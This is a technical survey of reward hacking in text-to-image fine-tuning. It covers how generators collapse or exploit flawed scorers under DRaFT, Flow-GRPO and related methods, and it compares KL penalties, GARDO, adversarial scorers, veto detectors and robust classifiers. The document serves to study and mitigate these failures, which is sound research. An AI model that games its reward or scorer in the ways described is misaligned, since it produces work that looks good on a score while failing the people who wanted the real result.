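Clark and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity as the reward for the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The CLIP score rose, but image quality fell after many steps. This result is harder to classify because they do not say whether the damage looked like noise or like a style.

The visible style could also hide a faint pattern that adds to the score. Scoring blurred or shifted copies of the collapsed images would have helped to reveal such a pattern, but Clark and colleagues do not report doing this.

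### Why maximizing the score leads to collapse

Suppose that a generator produces image x with probability p(x) for a given prompt, and that its score is r(x). The average score is

Σ p(x) r(x)

Moving probability from a lower-scoring image to a higher-scoring one always raises this sum, so its maximum is the highest single score. The generator reaches that maximum only by putting all its probability on the top-scoring image, or splitting it among images tied for the top score. If the scorer also ignores the prompt, as the aesthetic predictor does, the same image is best for every prompt.

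A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the generator for moving away from the original model's probabilities p₀(x). The objective becomes

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

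β log Z − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p*(x) )

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. The best generator therefore samples from p*. Deng and colleagues prove the same result for the whole chain of denoising steps, because nobody can directly compute the probability of a diffusion model's finished image. They also show that the divergence between two chains is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, so penalizing the first also limits the second.

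A made-up example with three images shows how much depends on β. The prompt is "shark", and the scores are on the LAION scale.

| Image | Score | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph of a shark | 5.5 | 70% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Dramatic painting of a shark | 6.0 | 29% | 39.1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Sunlit meadow without a shark | 7.0 | 1% | 3.7% | 81.0% | 100% |
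| Average score | – | 5.66 | 5.75 | 6.79 | 7.00 |

At β = 0.2, for instance, the meadow's unscaled weight is 0.01 × exp(7.0/0.2), which is 81% of the sum of all three weights. With β = 1 the generator makes dramatic sharks more often and seldom leaves the shark out, whereas with β = 0.2 it mostly produces meadows, although its average score is a point higher. The meadow becomes more common than the plain photograph once β drops below about 0.35.

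The formula also implies that an image the original model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Images that it produces very rarely need a very large advantage in score to become common. The KL penalty should therefore work well against images unlike anything the original model makes, but less well against a high-scoring style that the model already uses occasionally.

### A faulty scorer or a faulty objective

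Clark and colleagues concluded that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". On this view, a fast optimizer such as DRaFT is useful partly because it exposes a scorer's flaws, which researchers can then fix. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) disagreed, arguing that the fault lies in the objective. They proved the collapse result above for unpenalized maximization and argued that collapse would happen with any scorer.

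Two failed remedies from the DRaFT experiments support Jena and colleagues. Clark and colleagues tried randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, a technique called dropout, so that the generator could not rely on any one part. The images collapsed even when they switched off 95% of the units. Jena and colleagues explain that averaging over all the random choices gives another fixed scorer,

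r̃(x) = E[ r(x) with random parts switched off ]

which has a top-scoring image of its own. Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding differences between images in the same batch. This did change the objective and made the images more varied, but with a large weight on variety it lowered the aesthetic scores and produced overly stylized pictures.

The two groups are partly talking about different failures. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean the loss of variety, and their proof is convincing for that failure. Even a perfect scorer, which always gave the rating a person would give, would lead to a single best shark picture, but that picture would contain a shark and look good. The objective makes the generator settle on one image, which the scorer determines. When "shark" produces a lawn, the problem is the scorer, because its ratings don't depend on the prompt.

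Jena and colleagues' measurements also point to faults in the scorers. Images from their fine-tuned generators consistently had lower CLIP similarity to the prompts than images from the original models. The researchers noticed that the images had become more cartoonish and so fit prompts for photographs less well. PickScore and HPSv2 both take the prompt as input, so this failure can't be explained by a scorer not using the prompt.

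The dropout argument also applies to robust scorers. Adversarial training or randomized smoothing replaces r with another scorer, and unpenalized maximization will still collapse onto the image with the highest score under the new scorer. A robust scorer may make that image a better picture, but it cannot restore variety.

### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is LoRA scaling, which multiplies the added weights by a number α between 0 and 1 after training, so that a layer computes W₀x + αBAx. Changing α moves the generator smoothly between the original model (α = 0) and the fine-tuned one (α = 1) without further training.

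Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with a KL penalty and with early stopping, which uses a version of the model from earlier in training. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check for over-optimization. LoRA scaling gave the best combination of the two scores, but the two scorers are closely related, so this test may miss flaws they share. The KL penalty was the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and original models, applied only at the last denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps determine which of many possible pictures emerges and the late steps fill in detail. A penalty on the last step may therefore have done little to preserve variety.

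Jena and colleagues ran a broader comparison, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL separately on PickScore and HPSv2. They plotted the scores against measures of how much of the original model's variety the images had lost. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on the models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better on those trained on HPSv2. Tuning the KL penalty takes a lot of compute, because each strength needs its own training run, which took 32 GPU-hours. A strength that suited SDXL also caused training to break down on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

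Their own remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance, uses both models during sampling. At each step it computes

γ × original model's prediction + (1 − γ) × fine-tuned model's prediction

and lowers γ from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The original model thus chooses the composition and the fine-tuned one finishes the picture. This gave better trade-offs than LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, though the advantage was smaller on the models trained on HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also found its images more varied and better than those of plain DRaFT. The study did not compare it with LoRA scaling, which would have been the harder test. The method also relies on a good high-scoring picture lying close to each composition that the original model chooses. Jena and colleagues note that this usually holds for changes of style but may fail when the composition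 itself is wrong, such as when the prompt asks for four wolves and the original model starts on two.

PRDP provides the clearest evidence for the KL penalty on the aesthetic predictor. Its training method follows from the formula for p*. For two images a and b with the same prompt, Z cancels and

log( p*(a)/p₀(a) ) − log( p*(b)/p₀(b) ) = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

Deng and colleagues generated sets of images for each prompt and trained the generator until the left side matched the right. In practice, a and b stand for whole chains of denoising steps. They also limited how far each update could move the generator, because otherwise the images soon turned to noise.

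They then trained on the names of the 45 animals, with 512 scored images in each of 250 rounds. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, ended up making similar images regardless of the prompt. PRDP with β = 0.1 did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With β = 10, PRDP still clearly improved on the original model's aesthetic score, kept the right animals in the pictures, and did not lower the HPSv2 or PickScore scores. Only β differed between the two PRDP runs, so the penalty must account for the difference. These β values can't be compared with those in the shark example, because the scale of β depends on how the program sums or averages the penalty over the denoising steps.

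Zhang and colleagues approached the problem through reinforcement learning. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small additional network, the critic, to help estimate a reward for every denoising step, whereas DDPO uses only the finished image's score. Every ten rounds, TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons to random values so that it doesn't retain what it learned early in training. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that resetting the inactive neurons instead made over-optimization worse, since earlier research had found that such resets help.

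To measure over-optimization, they plotted held-out scores against the score each method was optimizing. This is a fairer test than comparing methods after the same amount of training, because a method can avoid over-optimization by learning slowly. At the same aesthetic score, TDPO-R had higher ImageReward scores than DDPO and AlignProp, and its images varied more in style and background. It also did better than a version with a KL penalty instead of the resets, though this result is less certain because the effect of a KL penalty depends strongly on its strength.

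LoRA scaling, early stopping and KL penalties all give up some of the score to stay closer to the original model, but none of them corrects the scorer. Later reinforcement learning experiments suggest that a KL penalty often only delays reward hacking. Researchers still use KL penalties, now combined with step-by-step rewards. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the final score from each partly denoised image, then uses that network's gradient at every step together with a KL penalty.

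## Reinforcement learning on image scorers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recorded many failures with the reinforcement learning methods that spread in 2025, from oversaturated colours to people not mentioned in the prompt. These methods use only the scores of finished images, so the scorer's gradient can't be the cause, as it could be with DRaFT, which passes that gradient directly into the generator's weights.

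### How Flow-GRPO learns from scores

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, to image generators. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and the scorer rates each one. Image i, with score rᵢ, then receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores in the group

Suppose four images of a shark score 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 6.0. Their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the sampling steps behind the fourth image more probable and those behind the first two less probable. For each step, the program divides the step's new probability by its old one to get a ratio ρ, and adds

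min( ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A )

to the objective, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A good image therefore stops contributing once its steps have become 1 + ε times as probable, which prevents large jumps. The developer can also subtract a KL penalty.

DDPO also compares each image's score with the average for its prompt, but it can need many rounds to estimate that average. Generating a group of images from the same prompt gives an estimate in one round.

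Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX posed another obstacle because they use flow matching, in which a network learns the direction from noise to image along a straight line. The sampler follows that direction without adding randomness. The same starting noise always gives the same image, so no step has alternatives that training could make more or less probable. *Flow-GRPO* makes this sampler random. In its experiments, training was much less efficient with less randomness.

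Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in score. If the four sharks had scored 5.40, 5.41, 5.42 and 5.45, their advantages would have been exactly the same, although the differences are 20 times smaller and may mean nothing. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO* that leaving out this division reduced reward hacking a little.

### Reward hacking without a gradient

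Reinforcement learning should be slow to find adversarial patterns, because random variations rarely contain them. But some images in a group will always be more colourful than others, and if the scorer gives colourful images higher scores, the method can learn that from the first batch.

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compare a fixed scorer with one that is retrained during fine-tuning. They collected 13,000 images from a stronger generator, one per prompt, and trained a scorer to tell them from the images of FLUX.1-dev. They then fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to raise the score, with or without using the score's gradient. In other runs, they kept retraining the scorer on the generator's latest images, which makes it a discriminator. The table gives results on UniGen-Bench, a test of prompt following, and HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 that builds on a vision-language model.

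| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Steps | UniGen-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Direct imitation of the 13,000 images | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Fixed scorer, with gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Fixed scorer, with gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Fixed scorer, no gradient | 50 | 55.81 | 8.03 |
| Discriminator, with gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Discriminator, no gradient | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

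With the fixed scorer, the training score kept rising in both versions while the other measures got worse. After 50 steps without the gradient, HPSv3 was already below its starting value, so removing the gradient doesn't prevent hacking. The table can't be used to tell which version is more prone to hacking, because a step of one method may change the generator more than a step of the other. With the discriminator, the gradient-free version learned faster but collapsed in longer training, while the gradient version remained stable.

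### Janus-Pro and four rewards

The most detailed study of the failures is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Its researchers trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens, so the score gradient has no direct path back to the generator. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and four rewards:

- HPSv2, the preference scorer
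- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

The LAION aesthetic predictor served only as a held-out scorer, along with PickScore and several others.

Training the smaller model on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores, so the run would have looked successful on the aesthetic score alone. After about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps, the measures began to collapse. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, an image-quality scorer. No reward consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore (which measures prompt matching) or UnifiedReward (which combines quality and matching).

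The images changed in ways that fit these scores. The HPSv2 reward produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours, while the Grounding DINO and ORM rewards produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four also left structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To test whether the scorers detect such artifacts, the researchers collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt.

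| Scorer | Prefers the clean image | Tie | Prefers the flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 picks the image without artifacts only slightly more often than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM give most pairs the same score, but when their scores differ, they usually favour the correct image. These results suggest that most of the training rewards fail to discourage artifacts rather than encourage them. If so, the extra limbs are partly a side effect of optimizing for other qualities, and the rewards do not correct it. The aesthetic predictor is more worrying because it scored the flawed image higher in 58% of pairs.

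### ArtifactReward and combinations of scorers

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is the researchers' own remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers as a score:

score = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

The model's weights stay fixed while an automatic procedure improves the question by repeatedly examining wrong answers, proposing new wordings and keeping the best ones. The procedure needs only about 200 labelled images. These are the same kind of images as in the 202 pairs, so ArtifactReward had an advantage over the other scorers in that test.

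The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows realism on the WISE benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o. The 7-billion-parameter results come from the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
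| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, but it usually lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating when HPSv2 was among the rewards. In the larger model trained on HPSv2, for example, that rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours became less vivid. The main weakness of this evidence is that the judges are multimodal language models, like ArtifactReward itself, and may make the same mistakes. The study has no human ratings of the trained generators.

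In the table, all four rewards made the smaller model's images more realistic than before training, despite the artifacts from reward hacking, but HPSv2 and Grounding DINO made the larger model's images less realistic. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that the benefits of training on a flawed scorer outweigh the damage.

Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO avoided the loss of realism in the larger model, but artifacts and oversaturation remained. Neither scorer reliably penalizes artifacts such as a misshapen racket, so the sum of their scores doesn't either.

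Averages can also hide how uneven the gains are. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimized for several scorers with gradients and counted the images that improved on every scorer. Even with their own method, which was designed to improve all the scores together, only 17% of images improved on all four.

### People, cartoons, empty backgrounds and garbled text

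Other experiments have revealed more shortcuts. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a preference scorer on top of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then used it to fine-tune the same generator with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. The held-out PickScore at first rose along with the training score, but later stalled or fell. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes when the prompt mentioned none, and drifting towards animation when the prompt didn't specify a style.

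*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports the opposite drift. Its researchers fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev and examined 205 failures of their best early version. The generator often replaced a requested illustration style with cinematic photorealism. It also added garbled writing, for instance on a napkin, when the prompt asked for no text. The two projects used different generators as well as different scorers, but the opposite drifts suggest that the style depends on which styles the scorer rates highly rather than on reinforcement learning itself.

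Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained generators on GenEval, an automatic test that checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. The objects came out correctly, but the backgrounds became plain or disappeared. GenEval does not reward scenery, and a plain background probably makes objects easier to detect. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward made the scenes richer. It also reduced and delayed the reward hacking, but the generators could still come to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough.

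### KL penalties as a delay

Liang and colleagues also compared runs with and without a KL penalty, and concluded that the penalty mainly changes how quickly hacking appears. The score rose more slowly with the penalty, but both runs showed similar hacking once they reached similar scores. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison. Liu and colleagues likewise found that KL penalties and clipping delayed the added people and the drift towards animation.

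The KL optimum from the section on DRaFT helps explain why. At that optimum, the relative probability of two images depends only on their scores and their original probabilities. If two images were equally likely before training and one scores higher because it contains an unrequested person, that image gains as much probability as if it had the same score because it was better. A stronger KL penalty shrinks both kinds of gain together.

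A KL penalty can greatly reduce the score gain from training. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. The average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a KL penalty, but only to 21.84 with one.

GARDO tries to avoid this cost by applying the penalty only where the score looks suspicious. For each image, it computes the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on the training score. It does the same for two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and subtracts their average:

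uncertainty = share beaten on the training score − average share beaten on the other two

An image that beats 95% of its batch on the training score but only 20% and 30% on the two other scores has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of them. It also periodically replaces the original model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty does not hold back all progress. To favour variety, it multiplies each above-average image's advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group.

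He et al. tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a reward for rendering requested text legibly. The last column measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
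| The same, with a KL penalty on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 1,400 steps, the model trained with GARDO rendered text more accurately than the one trained with unpenalized GRPO, and lost much less quality. A given score can therefore be reached with less damage, and a selective penalty can do more than delay that damage. The result was weaker when He and colleagues trained on GenEval. GARDO matched unpenalized GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95, and its HPSv3 score of 9.27 was above GRPO's 6.73 but still below the original model's 9.70.

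GARDO also depends on the other two scorers giving different ratings from the reward when the reward overrates a flawed image. If the reward were HPSv2 and the flaw an extra arm, the 202 pairs above suggest that the aesthetic predictor might well overrate the image too. He and colleagues tested GARDO on rewards for text and objects, where a scorer trained on human preferences provides a more independent check.

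### Retraining the scorer during optimization

Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, retrains the scorer as the generator changes, whereas a fixed scorer can't adapt to images that exploit it. When PickScore is the reward, Adv-GRPO compares the average score of generated images with that of reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of hacking and adjusts the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart.

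Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost as high as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but human evaluators preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images in 70% of comparisons. Some of the scorer's bias remained. Mao and colleagues found that training on PickScore still tended to lower image quality compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3.

A discriminator based on DINOv2, a vision network trained without text, gave more even results. DINOv2 stayed fixed while a small classifier was trained on its features, some describing the whole image and others small patches. Evaluators preferred the resulting generator to the original on aesthetics, quality and prompt matching, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. Against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, it won 93.5% of the comparisons on quality. Part of the improvement must come from having good examples to imitate, but the method also won over 70% of comparisons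 on quality and aesthetics against plain fine-tuning on reference images.

Ma and colleagues caution that discriminators of this type may not enforce a match between image and text, because a network such as DINO, or CLIP's image encoder on its own, does not receive the prompt. For their main experiments they chose a vision-language model that receives both image and prompt. Mao and colleagues' DINO-based discriminator raised the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, which suggests that the limitation need not be serious. Still, it could not directly penalize a beautiful picture of the wrong thing, and the better matching may reflect Qwen-Image's ability to follow prompts.

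"Adversarial" has a different meaning here than in adversarial training for robustness, which uses images that differ from ordinary ones only by small, deliberately chosen changes. A discriminator learns from whatever the generator produces, including images with added people or garish colours. It can therefore learn to penalize a visible shortcut after the generator starts using it, provided that the reference images lack that feature.

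### Vetoes for known hacks

The rubric project took a more direct approach and wrote detectors for the two hacks it had found in FLUX.2-dev. A vision-language model checks images for garbled text. To detect drift towards photorealism, it compares the image with one the original model made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single image how much the style has changed. Each detector runs only when the feature it looks for would conflict with the prompt, since photorealism, for example, is not a fault when the prompt asks for a photograph.

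The detectors act as vetoes on the preference score. If z is the normalized preference score and v is 1 when a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

z − v · max(z, 0)

A hacked image loses any positive preference score, but an image without hacks earns nothing extra.

The best version of FLUX.2-dev trained with the preference scorer as its only reward won just 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash on 1,000 prompts. Adding checklists for requested content and unwanted additions raised the win rate to 64.2%. Adding the vetoes left the win rate almost unchanged at 63.5%, although the model won more often on clean text. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without vetoes gave 66.0%.

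The form of the penalty mattered more. Adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward as an ordinary score gave a win rate of only 52.6%, probably because the generator learned to exploit the detectors too.

Human votes on the Arena leaderboard confirm the overall gain. The original model was rated 1,133, the version without vetoes 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original, but the 12-point difference between the last two versions is too small to credit to the vetoes with any confidence.

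### Which failures robustness would leave in place

Added people, changes of style, garbled writing, oversaturated colours and missing backgrounds are all visible shortcuts. Adversarial training covers only slight alterations, so a scorer could still reward these shortcuts after it, just as the aesthetic predictor could still give cityscapes higher scores.

Two of the scorers above offer some evidence about robust scorers, because their training included random noise. The rubric project added pixel noise to the images when training its preference scorer, and its generator still learned visible hacks. Liu and colleagues' scorer by default rates a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise in the generator's compressed image space, so over many images the generator optimizes something close to a smoothed score. When they redrew the noise ten times for each of 1,000 image pairs, the less common ranking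 came up only 2.3% of the time. The scorer's rankings thus change little under heavy noise, and it still favored people and animation. However, random noise is a weaker test than adversarial training, and none of these experiments used an adversarially trained scorer.

Structural artifacts are also unlikely to disappear, because scorers respond too little even to large changes such as an extra arm. Making a scorer less sensitive to small details could even make it worse at detecting a bent racket.

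The most plausible exception comes from He and colleagues' unpenalized runs, which produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds and ripples beside sharp edges. A robust text reader or object detector might remove the incentive to produce noise if the noise raised the original scorer's output, but it would not help if the noise was damage that didn't affect the reward. Scoring the same images again after a slight blur would help distinguish these explanations.

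## Generating images from a single adversarially robust classifier

An image classifier estimates how likely an image is to show each of a fixed set of objects. Classifiers offer a simple way to see how adversarial training changes an optimization target. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) produced recognizable pictures without a generator by following the gradients of one adversarially trained classifier.

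### From coarse colours to a recognizable object

Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier with the adversarial training described in the introduction. For ImageNet, they limited each change to a Euclidean length of 3, which would alter each of an image's 150,528 colour values by about 2/255 if spread evenly. The classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, which shows how much training for robustness can reduce accuracy.

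To draw a picture of class y, they followed these steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the training images of class y, and draw a random image x₀ from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. (For ImageNet, they did this at a quarter of the resolution and enlarged the result.)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L(x, y) = −log p(y | x), and move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and so raises the probability of class y.
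3. If the image is now further than ε from x₀, bring it back to that distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken 60 steps.

For ImageNet, ε was 40, about 13 times the limit used in training. A change of that length alters each colour value by about 26/255. So the gradients stayed useful far beyond the small changes the classifier had learned to resist.

The random starting image provides variety, because following the gradient from a fixed image always gives the same result. It also provides typical colours and a rough layout for the class.

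With small changes to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing patches, turned sketches of animals into detailed images and enlarged small pictures. To fill in a patch, for example, Santurkar and colleagues added a penalty for changing any pixel outside it. For eightfold enlargement, the signal-to-noise ratio was only slightly higher than with ordinary interpolation (21.53 versus 21.30 decibels).

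### Why an ordinary classifier draws noise

When an ordinary classifier's gradient turns a photograph grainy instead of drawing the target class, the optimizer has not failed, because the class score does rise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how easy it is to find meaningless images with high scores. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the target class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the images varied:

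d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here the λs are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

d was about 3,060 for an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. CLIP gave a similar result at full resolution. Salvatore and colleagues required a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the text, about twice what a real photograph typically reaches, and still found d above 135,000 out of 150,528. d was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

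Random noise already varies in every direction, so these figures mainly show that almost any starting point is close to a high-scoring image. Gradient ascent stops at one of these nearby images, and hardly any of them look like the target.

Robust training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Across 18 networks, d fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust networks had values far above those of real photographs. Only the classes with the lowest values showed signs of matching human perception. The starting images that Santurkar and colleagues chose therefore probably explain part of their results, although the two procedures also differ in when they stop.

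### Inception Scores and a horse made of sky

Santurkar and colleagues evaluated their images with the Inception Score, which uses the class probabilities from an Inception network:

Inception Score = exp( average over images of KL( p(class | image) ‖ p(class) ) )

The KL divergence is large when the network is confident about an image and its prediction differs from the average prediction p(class) for the whole set. A high score therefore requires a varied set of images that are each easy to classify. The table compares the robust classifier with two generators of the time that were trained against a discriminator.

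| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On CIFAR-10 the robust classifier did clearly worse than both generators. On ImageNet it had a higher Inception Score than BigGAN but a much worse FID, 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which often carry over from one network to another. The Inception Score rises with classifier confidence, which the procedure also optimizes, so it is a poor held-out measure here. The paper's randomly chosen samples are better evidence that the images are recognizable, though people did not rate them.

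A robust classifier can also learn a visible shortcut. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on only horses and zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. This worked when adversarial training limited the Euclidean length of the change to each image. When it limited the change to each colour value instead, the classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and the translation failed. They suggest that such a simple task does little to make a classifier learn what the animals look like, and recommend richer datasets.

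### Refining the output of other generators

In *BIGRoC*, Ganz and Elad (2021) used a robust classifier to refine images that any generator had already made. They changed each image in seven steps to raise the classifier's score for its intended class. They kept the total change small for strong generators, with a length of 1.5 for the best diffusion model at 128 × 128 pixels. If an image had no intended class, they used the class the classifier scored as most likely.

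| Generator | Dataset | FID before | FID after | Inception Score before | Inception Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 152.04 | 88.68 | 3.05 | 6.27 |
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 7.45 | 6.79 | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| Diff BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 4.37 | 3.95 | 9.48 | 9.61 |
| Guided diffusion | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 2.97 | 2.53 | 141.37 | 169.73 |
| Guided diffusion | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 3.94 | 3.63 | 215.84 | 260.02 |

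The rise from 9.48 to 9.61 is small and open to the same doubt as the earlier Inception Scores, but the improvement in FID and a human survey support it. Ganz and Elad showed people 100 guided-diffusion images, each paired with its refined version. Across 1,038 answers, people preferred the refined image 56% of the time and the original 19% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. The refined images had sharper edges and more contrast, which people evidently liked, although some preference scorers overrate these qualities.

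Refining guided diffusion's images with an ordinary classifier worsened their FID from 2.97 to 3.19. Using a classifier trained on noisy images instead improved it to 2.77, and using the robust classifier improved it to 2.53.

With a weaker generator, even the ordinary classifier helped. It lowered the FID of WGAN-GP's CIFAR-10 images from 22.32 to 19.71, while robust classifiers trained with limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 lowered it to 18.79, 16.28 and 15.87. Ordinary gradients therefore contain some useful information as well as noise. That information may help poor images more than the noise hurts them, while good images have less to gain. Ganz and Elad kept the other settings fixed in these comparisons, so the ordinary classifier might have done somewhat better with settings tuned for it.

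### Other ways to get aligned gradients

Smoothed classifiers have aligned gradients too. Kaur and colleagues estimated these by adding 20 samples of noise to the image and averaging the gradients. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the procedure scattered features of the target class over the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object.

Averaging alone cannot improve the gradient of a linear scorer, as the introduction showed. But Kaur and colleagues also trained the underlying network on noisy images. For a linear model, this is equivalent to penalizing the squared weights, so it changes the gradient.

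To test whether aligned gradients produce robustness, Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on unaltered images only, with the loss

classification loss + λ Σ ( 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ), summed over classes c

where f_c is the score for class c and g(x, c) is a direction that should make image x look more like class c. The cosine depends only on the gradient's direction, so the extra term does not directly force the gradient to be small. In the crudest version, g pointed from x to one arbitrary training image of class c. The best version took g from a diffusion model, as the difference between its predictions with and without the class label.

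The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each ResNet-18 classified correctly. The attacks limited either the length of the change to 0.5 or the change in each colour value to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Length limit | Colour-value limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
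| Adversarial, length limit | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, colour-value limit | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

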